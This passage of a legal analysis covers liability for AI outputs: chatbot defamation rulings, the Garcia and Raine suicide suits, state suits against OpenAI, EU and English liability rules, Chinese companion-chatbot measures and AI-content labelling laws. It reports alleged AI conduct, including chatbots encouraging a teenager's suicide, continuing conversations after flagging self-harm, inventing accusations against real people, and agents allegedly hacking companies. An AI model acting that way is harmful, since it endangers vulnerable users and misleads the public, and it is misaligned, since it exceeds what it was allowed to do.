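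She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject. One rejection had reached Mobley at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. The judge distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet, which employers might use to sort applicants by their own criteria. She treated Workday itself as the agent, and its software as the means by which it did the employers' work.

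This early ruling assumes Mobley's allegations are true. In May 2025 the judge let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over forty, again without deciding whether Workday had discriminated.

The reasoning avoids the Restatement's objection that a program cannot be an agent, but it applies only where a principal has delegated a task. It could apply to Air Canada's chatbot if an outside company ran the chatbot and made decisions about refunds. It does not apply to Liang's app, because no other business had asked the company to answer questions on its behalf.

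### Falsehoods about other people

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. Campact, a German campaigning association, is funded by private donations. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question on the social network X by listing Campact among organisations that relied heavily on state money. On 23 September a court in Hamburg ordered the operator of Grok's account to stop spreading the claim.

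LG Hamburg (2025) considered it irrelevant that an AI system had written the post. The court reasoned that users would give Grok's answers special weight because its own output described them as based on facts, and that the operator had made the statement its own by presenting it on its account. The order is weak authority because the judges issued it without a hearing, the operator offered no evidence that the claim was true, and the reasoning on attribution is two sentences long. The main proceedings were still pending when heise's *LG Hamburg* reported the order.

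A Munich court gave fuller reasons on 28 May 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about summaries that appeared in searches for the publisher's online shop with the word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. The summaries affirmed the suspicion and linked the publishers to unrelated companies. Their main cited source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

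Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links. German law protects search engines on that ground, making them liable for a page in their results only once they know of an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I (2026) refused to extend this protection to the summaries. Google cannot investigate every website it lists, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on. The summaries, unlike search results, are not necessary for using the internet. Readers may also take a self-contained answer at face value, as they do a newspaper's front page, even if further reading would correct it.

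The court also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. None of the linked websites had made the accusation, so if Google had not made it either, there was nobody the court could order to stop. This is a strong argument for attributing the statement to Google, though it does not show how careful Google had been. The order is interim and requires no fault, but a claimant seeking damages would generally also have to prove carelessness.

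In England, liability for defamation depends on who "published" the statement. In its draft, the Taskforce asked whether the creator of an AI system was a primary publisher, who produces defamatory material, or a secondary one, who passes it on. In the final version, it asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. A business that deploys AI to publish statements to the public is likely to meet this test, as is anyone who reviews the output before publication.

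Reviewing AI output can therefore make the reviewer a publisher, but a company that skips review may lose defences that a human author would have had. Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. The judges in GEMA's case against OpenAI reached a similar result when they held that a model could not quote or make a pastiche.

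An American court reached the opposite result from the German ones. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled against him without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link he supplied. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

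Much of the difference comes from the facts. One sceptical journalist saw the claim about Walters, while the Grok post and Google's summaries were open to the public. The two legal systems also treat warnings differently. The Georgia judge relied heavily on them, whereas the Munich judges found that Google's summaries did not indicate that they might be unreliable. The Munich judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer, an argument that also applies to ChatGPT.

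Another complication in American law is Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that the statute does not cover accusations that an AI company's own system composes. Like the Munich judges, it points out that under the ordinary rule the victim can still sue the original author, but a generated accusation has no other author.

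A Chinese claimant like Walters might have a better chance than Liang did, because Chinese law protects reputation as a personality right. Liang alleged only financial harm and proved none. In *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, Zhu (2026) proposes that defendants sued as handlers of personal information should have to prove that they were not at fault, with ordinary fault rules for other defendants. That proposal could help Walters but not Campact, because only human beings have personal information.

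## Deaths and injuries blamed on chatbots

Liang lost his case in Hangzhou partly because he could not prove that the false answer had caused him any loss. American families have sued chatbot companies for damages over the suicides of relatives. They allege that a chatbot encouraged the suicide, or continued the conversation after detecting the danger. No court appears to have decided such a claim after a trial, so most accounts of what the companies did are still allegations.

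### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother, he came to believe he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he asked the character what it would think if he came home to it right then. The chatbot urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

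His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

The developer argued that strict liability for defective products did not apply because its app was not a product. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the harm came from design defects, such as the lack of an age check, but not insofar as it came from the ideas expressed in the app. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict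 Liability Law*.

This let her avoid deciding who had written the character's words, because releasing an app with those features was plainly the developer's own act. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the division illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about some features. Garcia complained, for example, that characters insisted they were real people, and that defect consists entirely of words. But a jury can assess a missing age check without reading any conversations.

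The defendants also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, relying on their users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that they could raise their users' rights, but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Goldman replies that stringing words together is speech, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He suspects the defendants left that question open because a company that claims the words as its own speech will find it harder to deny publishing them when sued for defamation.

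The claim also reached up the supply chain to Google, where the founders had built a chatbot model. Google refused to release it in 2021, and they left to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the app's model had originated at Google and could not have run without Google's specialised hardware. Conway held that, on those allegations, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Conway also said that merely using technology Google had made public would not have been enough, so the ruling does not make every developer who lets others build on its model strictly liable for the results, as Goldman worries it could.

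Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong. Google staff had warned that people read machine text as though it came from someone with "accountability for what is said". Garcia based her description of the defect on this warning, alleging that the app led a child to see a person behind the words when there was none.

The case settled before anyone tested these allegations. ABC 17 News reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the settlement with the developer, the founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's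 preliminary view, and no appeal court will review it.

### Misuse and warnings in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors, with claims including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to keep people talking and hurried its safety testing. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in.

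OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its other defences include misuse, the fault of others and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an automated news summary. The company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cites its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the terms also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

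The misuse defence looks weak. A manufacturer can usually rely on misuse only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and a company that prohibits conversations about self-harm has foreseen them. The hundred or so referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest that the safeguards had some effect. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued, which is close to what the parents allege.

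Causation may be the hardest thing for the Raines to prove. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to protect the person or caused the mental state that led to the death. Proving that the chatbot responded badly would therefore not be enough.

Charbel Habib's son Mathias died in Lebanon at the age of 15. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that Mathias had written about the suffering of "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting, and that his father found the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia" 32 times in three ChatGPT sessions. The repetition is good evidence that the conversations influenced how Mathias thought about himself, but much weaker evidence that he would have lived without them.

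In February 2026 a judge combined several of these suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families were still pursuing OpenAI in the San Francisco court at the start of December.

OpenAI cannot blame the victim when the user harmed somebody else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that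 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit. The ruling concerned the overlap with state proceedings and did not decide liability.

### The attorneys general

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

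The eight October suits rely on consumer protection law. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. They say OpenAI could foresee this and misled the public about its safety testing. They also accuse it of releasing rogue AI agents that hacked into other companies.

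Consumer protection law gives the states an easier route to liability than the families have. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), Florida's lawyers define a deceptive act as one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If OpenAI's advertising, which is clearly the company's own statement, exaggerated how safe ChatGPT was, Florida can seek penalties of up to 10,000 dollars for each wilful violation without proving that a particular conversation led to a particular death.

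Florida goes further in one count, alleging that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. That claim works only if a court treats the chatbot's manner of speaking as a statement by OpenAI to its customers. The argument is reasonable, because OpenAI chose that manner for every user, even though no employee chose the words of any one reply.

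Florida added claims for negligence and strict product liability, and sued Altman personally. The state alleges that he decided which features went into ChatGPT and released GPT-4o without enough safety review. If the state can prove this, it will have identified a person whose decisions can be examined. Without such proof, Altman would not be liable for the company's wrongs merely because he runs it.

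OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, and wants rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. No court appears to have ruled on any of the nine suits.

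### A defence removed in California

California's legislature had meanwhile passed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that the software acted alone. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026 and would have barred Aesthetify's defence had it been raised in California. Defendants can still make any other argument.

This change would affect a lawsuit over the hardware shop's assistant, which recommended mixing two cleaning products. Suppose the poisoned neighbour sues the shop in California for carelessness, claiming 100,000 dollars in medical bills and 200,000 dollars for her suffering. The shop's lawyer would like to tell the jury that nobody at the shop wrote or approved the advice, that the assistant came up with it by itself, and that this independent event breaks the link between the shop's decisions and the gas. A judge might have rejected that argument even before the change,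 but now the lawyer may not make it.

The lawyer can still argue that the customer coaxed the assistant into the answer, that the developer knew about the flaw and told nobody, or that the shop's tests found no problem. If the jury blames the developer for 50 per cent of the harm, the shop for 30 and the customer for 20, the shop owes 60,000 dollars for the neighbour's suffering. Under California's general rules she can also collect all her medical bills from the shop, which may then seek contributions from the others. The jury can't assign a share to the assistant. If the jurors find that everyone took reasonable care, the neighbour gets nothing for negligence, because AB 316 creates no liability of its own.

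Although a company may not argue that the AI did it, it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it. In a negligence case, the two arguments can have the same effect, particularly when nobody can predict the model's individual answers. A judge will have to decide how broadly to define the risk that the company should have foreseen. The shop could easily have predicted that a cleaning assistant might suggest a dangerous mixture, though it could hardly have predicted this exact recommendation.

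OpenAI's reported defences in the Raine case are all of a kind that AB 316 still allows, and it is unclear whether the law applies to deaths before 2026. The law is therefore likely to have little effect on the current suits. It may matter more for AI agents that take steps nobody asked for, since their developers have more reason to blame the software.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, counts software as a product, avoiding much of the argument about whether apps qualify. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that supplies a component, such as the underlying model, can be liable alongside the company that sells the finished product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

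The injuries it covers include medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health, which matters for claims about chatbots.

A claimant must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume the defect or the link in some cases. If the poisoned neighbour lived in France and made a plausible case, she could ask the court to order the assistant's provider to disclose evidence such as its test records. If the provider refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. It would also presume a defect if she showed that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction had caused the damage. Once she had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused the damage if the damage was of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

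A further presumption suits AI systems especially well. If the technology's complexity made it excessively difficult for the neighbour to prove a defect or its link to the harm, she would need to show only that the defect or link was likely, and the court would then presume it. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions.

European claimants may still run into the problem that Judge Conway faced in Florida, because under the directive's preamble information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, which gave one reader a severe skin reaction. The court held that the bad health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue the same about a chatbot's answer. The claimant's best reply is that the newspaper only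 carried a columnist's mistake, whereas the assistant's software produced the dangerous answer itself, and people expect it to produce safe ones. No court has settled the point under the new directive.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI could still use much of its argument about Adam Raine. But a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so the neighbour could recover full compensation from the provider even though a customer mixed the chemicals.

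Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 act. The deadline matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. If a legislature misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

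In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people whose harm product liability does not cover, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by an AI system. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a relevant duty, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output, which is the hardest step for an outsider to prove.

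In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the European Parliament and the member states to agree, and it did so later that year. Businesses had argued that the product liability rules and the AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. The announcement coincided with a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of technology, but the Commission denied that it had yielded to American pressure. Claims based on fault now depend on each country's own rules of proof.

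### Negligence in England

English product liability law still covers software mainly when it is built into a physical object, so the family of someone harmed by a chatbot would probably have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement applies the ordinary rules of negligence to AI, which address several of the arguments in the American suits.

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. English judges relax this test in some cases where several causes combined. In a 1956 case, a foundry worker had fallen ill from breathing dust, only part of which came from his employer's breach of duty. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the employer liable because that part had made a material contribution to the disease. A family could argue by analogy that months of chatbot conversations had contributed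 to a depression that also had other causes. The analogy is imperfect because doctors can describe how dust builds up in the lungs, but nobody can measure how much a conversation adds to depression.

English courts are less inclined than American courts to treat suicide as breaking the chain of causation. In 1999 the House of Lords held the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, because they had a duty to guard against it. The Lords halved the damages because he had acted deliberately and was of sound mind. A chatbot provider does not have custody of its users and might not owe them such a duty. If it did, perhaps because its system had repeatedly flagged a particular child's messages, it could not escape liability just because the death was a suicide.

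A non-delegable duty stays with the person who owes it, whoever does the work. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for the negligence of outside contractors who ran its swimming lessons, after a pupil suffered a serious brain injury. The court's conditions included negligence by the third party who carried out the task. If a school or hospital put a chatbot in charge of a vulnerable person's care, that condition would not be met, because software cannot be negligent. Vicarious liability fails for the same reason. A claimant could still argue that the school or hospital had failed in its own duty, by using an unsuitable system or leaving it unsupervised.

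The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It planned to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026. Until Parliament changes the law, a family in London may have to prove carelessness where a family in Paris would only have to prove a defect.

### China's rules for human-like chatbots

The Hangzhou court held that providers of emotional companionship services owe their users more care than providers of general chatbots do. It did not need to apply that standard, because Liang was an adult with no proven loss. It did not decide what a provider owes a vulnerable user who is actually harmed.

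China has since regulated such services through interim measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that covered services which imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or foster addiction. It required them to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to prompt anyone who had used the service for two hours without a break to pause. It also required a guardian's consent for children to use emotional companionship services.

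The draft also covered the point where the American families say the companies failed. Providers had to be able to recognise extreme emotions and dependence, and to intervene. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages and nobody acted. Under a rule like this, a Chinese family with the same evidence could point to a specific duty the provider had breached, whereas an American family has to persuade a jury that a careful company would have stepped in.

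Such a duty requires providers to monitor intimate conversations closely to detect a crisis, and a teenager who knows that an app may alert his parents might tell it less. Detection software will also raise false alarms, and calling a guardian could do harm if the guardian is the source of the distress. The drafters accepted these drawbacks for explicit threats, where the case for stepping in is strongest.

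Regulators enforce the measures, which are administrative rules. They do not give a family a right to damages, so its claim would still rest on the Civil Code's fault rules. The breach would be good evidence of fault. If the chatbot had actively encouraged suicide, the Hangzhou court's strict duty to review harmful content would make fault even easier to prove. The family would then have to show that the user would probably have survived if a human operator had taken over in time.

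## Labels on AI-generated content

China's rules for human-like chatbots require providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine. People who see a generated video reposted elsewhere don't get that reminder, so legislators have begun to require labels that stay with the content.

Suppose a man uses an online video generator to make a fake video of a famous television gardener saying that a hardware shop's weedkiller killed her dog. He posts it on a social network, and a stranger downloads it, crops it and posts it on another network. The generator's provider, the man, the two networks and the stranger could each have told viewers that the video was fake. China, the European Union and California expect a label from different parties in this chain, while the United Kingdom does not require anyone to add one.

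### China's chain of labels

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, impose duties on almost everyone in the chain. According to the translation in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the provider must put a visible label on the video's opening screen or around the player, and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file. The hidden label identifies the video as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage but do not require providers to add a digital watermark.

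If the man downloads the video, his copy must also carry the visible label unless he asks for one without it. The provider may agree once its service agreement has told him that he is now responsible for the visible label. It must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which may help the authorities to trace him.

When he posts the video, he must declare that it is AI-generated and use the network's labelling function. The network must also check the file. If it finds a hidden label, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the man has declared AI use, it tells them that the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the network detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the video as suspected AI content. In each case it adds its own name or code to the metadata.

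Oddly, the network gives more weight to information in the file than to the user's own admission. The third category also puts people who use no AI at risk of being wrongly labeled, because detection software makes mistakes, and the measures contain no procedure for contesting a label.

The stranger has duties too. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so, and anyone who publishes generated content must declare it. The measures make no exception for someone who does not know that a video is fake. Such a person cannot sensibly declare it, so the second network's own check will probably matter more than the stranger's honesty.

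A department head at the Cyberspace Administration of China presents labelling as a response to the use of AI to fabricate and spread false information, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. But the duty to label depends on whether AI generated the content, not on whether the content is false. The measures set no fines of their own and leave regulators to punish breaches under existing laws. They also give the gardener and the shop no right to damages, so both would have to sue under the ordinary law on reputation.

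### The dead livestreamer

A Beijing court applied that law in March 2026. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), an internet user made AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely portrayed the host as anxious and sleepless, needing pills and alcohol to get through work and streaming 15 hours a day under pressure. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation.

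The agency won. The court held that people who use AI must check that its output is true and credible before they publish it. The user, who had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources, had to apologise and pay compensation. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, commented that nobody can use the AI origin of content to avoid responsibility for its truth and legality. *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (MLex, 2026), which appears to describe the same judgment, reports that the defendant had tried to use AI authorship as a defence.

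The defence was weak because the user could be liable for the claims without being their author, just as a person can be liable for repeating a rumour someone else started. The user decided to publish them, whatever the software contributed. Liang's case in Hangzhou was harder because only he saw the app's false answer, and no person had decided to publish it.

Users can meet the duty to verify, because they can leave out any claim they cannot check. When ChatGPT gave the journalist Frederick Riehl a false accusation against Mark Walters, he checked it and did not publish it.

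The press accounts do not show how much the missing label mattered. A label would not have made the claims about pills true, but it might have led some viewers to doubt them. The Hangzhou court recognised a duty to warn users that answers may be wrong. Such a warning addresses accuracy, whereas a label only gives the content's origin. The missing label was probably most useful to the agency as evidence of carelessness. The accounts also omit the amount of compensation and mention no appeal.

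The guidelines on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 should carry more weight than one local ruling. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a user who deliberately prompts a system to generate infringing content can be liable for the harm. A provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it of infringing content. Nobody may make or distribute a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent, and a victim facing serious and irreversible harm can ask for an injunction.

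Under these guidelines, the man would be liable to the gardener even if he had labelled the video correctly, because she never agreed to the use of her face and voice. The provider must label every video from the start but, at least by Xinhua's account, is liable to her for this one only after a warning.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a video generator to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A deployer must tell viewers visibly or audibly that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, since viewers would need software to find it.

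The Act defines a deepfake as a generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The test is objective, so the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. The gardener's video plainly meets it, but one of the Commission's examples, a video of mice arguing about cheese, does not.

Whether anyone must label the video therefore depends on who made it. If a rival shop made it, the shop is a deployer and must disclose that the video is fake. The shop's employees have no separate duty, and the shop would still have to disclose if it hired a freelancer to make the video. But a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer.

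The man in the example acts for himself, and the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. According to a summary on Mondaq, its draft guidelines denied the exemption for public deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest. The final passage on personal use omits this limit.

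The final position is hard to justify by the harm involved, since the video deceives viewers just as much whether it comes from a rival or a prankster. It could also be challenged, because the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. In Lindqvist (2003), the court held that a similar exemption in data protection law does not cover publication on the internet to an indefinite number of people. If it read "purely personal" the same way here, the man would have to label his video.

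A stranger who reposts the video is not a deployer, because they did not use the AI system, and neither are the networks, which only distribute what others made. The Commission encourages networks to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and it lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one way to do so. Chinese networks must check every upload for a hidden label, but small European networks do not have to.

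Article 50 also covers AI systems that deal directly with people, including AI agents. On the Commission's reading, a provider must design an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This addresses attribution unusually directly, because a person who receives an agent's email or offer learns at once whom to hold to it. Because the provider cannot always predict when its agent will encounter a person, the agent must disclose itself wherever an encounter is reasonably likely.

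For sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, disclosure is not enough. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a 2026 amendment to the AI Act prohibits systems that generate them without the person's consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intends such output, or if the system's design makes it reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for that purpose. Both are therefore responsible for harm they intend, but only the provider, which can change the system, is also responsible for failing to prevent it.

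### The dates now in force

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set, but providers of systems already on the market before then had longer to mark their output. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving them until 2 February 2027. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026, which has now passed. From August, deployers had to disclose deepfakes and chatbots had to identify themselves. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

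A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Any affected person can complain to the authorities, but the gardener would have to seek damages under national law.

On 10 June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It asks providers to combine digitally signed metadata with other kinds of marking, so that a mark may survive if one layer fails (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). On 18 November the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the provider section (European Commission, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral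 and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list and will have to show in another way that they comply.

### Text that an editor has approved

Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. If a local newspaper has a language model write up the dispute over the weedkiller, it must tell its readers. It need not do so if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

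The Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the article does not count as review. If the model rewrites a paragraph after the editor approves the article, the exception no longer applies. The newspaper must also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

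Under the exception, an editor who checks the machine's article and approves it unchanged can publish it without a label. In the Munich logo case, by contrast, the court would call a person the author only if his creative choices dominated the output. The article may therefore have no author in copyright law, which depends on who made the expression, and still count as the newspaper's own speech for disclosure purposes, because the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

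Deepfakes get no such exception, even if editors have approved them. The guidelines do not explain the difference, but there is a good reason for it. Readers largely rely on the publisher for the truth of an article, and an editor can check a statement and take responsibility for it. Viewers, however, tend to take a video as evidence that something happened, and editorial review cannot turn an invented scene into a recording of a real event. Evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes must still be disclosed, but under a lighter rule that the disclosure must not spoil the work.

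This arrangement does not help readers who want to know whether a machine wrote the article. It may also be hard to enforce, since a regulator cannot tell from the published text whether anybody checked the facts. A newspaper that wants to rely on the exception would be wise to keep records, much as Chinese copyright claimants now have to.

### California's hidden disclosure

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, puts its main duties on providers of AI systems and none on people who post the content. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), it covers publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly visitors. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the output, offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system, and give users the option of a visible label.

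The man could therefore lawfully post his video with no visible label, and so could the rival shop. A suspicious viewer could run the file through the provider's tool, but she would have to guess which provider to try. The penalty for a missing hidden disclosure is $5,000 per violation, and only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can seek it.

In 2025 the legislature passed AB 853, which moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and for sites that host AI systems for download. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data (information about a file's origin) and show it to users, and they may not remove it. Hosting sites may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required disclosures. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he acknowledged concerns about technical feasibility and asked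 the legislature for a follow-up law in 2026.

The choice that SB 942 leaves to users may help it survive in court. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down a different California law, which let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content on social media but exempted satirists who labelled their work. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he held the law both censored speech and compelled it. An American law that copied China's requirement that users declare AI use would be open to the same objection. A hidden disclosure by the provider compels the speaker to say much less, although a provider could still argue that the state is dictating its speech.

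Federal politicians have tried to block state AI laws in general, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. President Trump's order of December 2025 told officials to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Neither the proposed moratorium nor the order repealed SB 942.

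### No general duty in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, neither the provider nor the man has to label the video. The government confirmed in its March 2026 report on copyright that there is no general duty to label AI-generated content, though many services do so anyway. Most respondents to its consultation supported labelling in principle. Many also pointed out that artists use AI as one tool among several, and wanted labelling rules for wholly generated content and a more nuanced approach to the rest. The government proposed to work with industry on best practice, and ministers promised a taskforce on labelling.

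This leaves the gardener and the shop with ordinary law. The shop could sue the man for libel if the video caused it serious financial loss. The gardener might argue that the video damages her reputation or falsely uses her name. If she had died, her family could not sue over lies about her, because English libel law does not protect the dead. A company like the livestreamer's agency could still sue over its own reputation. The government is considering a new right over digital replicas of a person's face or voice.

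The lack of a labelling duty is a problem for the plan to abolish section 9(3), which protects computer-generated works with no human author. If that protection goes, a picture's copyright status will depend on whether a human made it, which often only the person who published it will know.

### Labels that disappear

Good measurements of compliance are scarce. Chinese regulators publish enforcement totals. China Daily's account of the livestreamer case cites a crackdown that removed more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and over six million pieces of illegal information. Those figures reflect how active the regulators were and cover more than labelling, and they do not show what share of generated videos carry a label.

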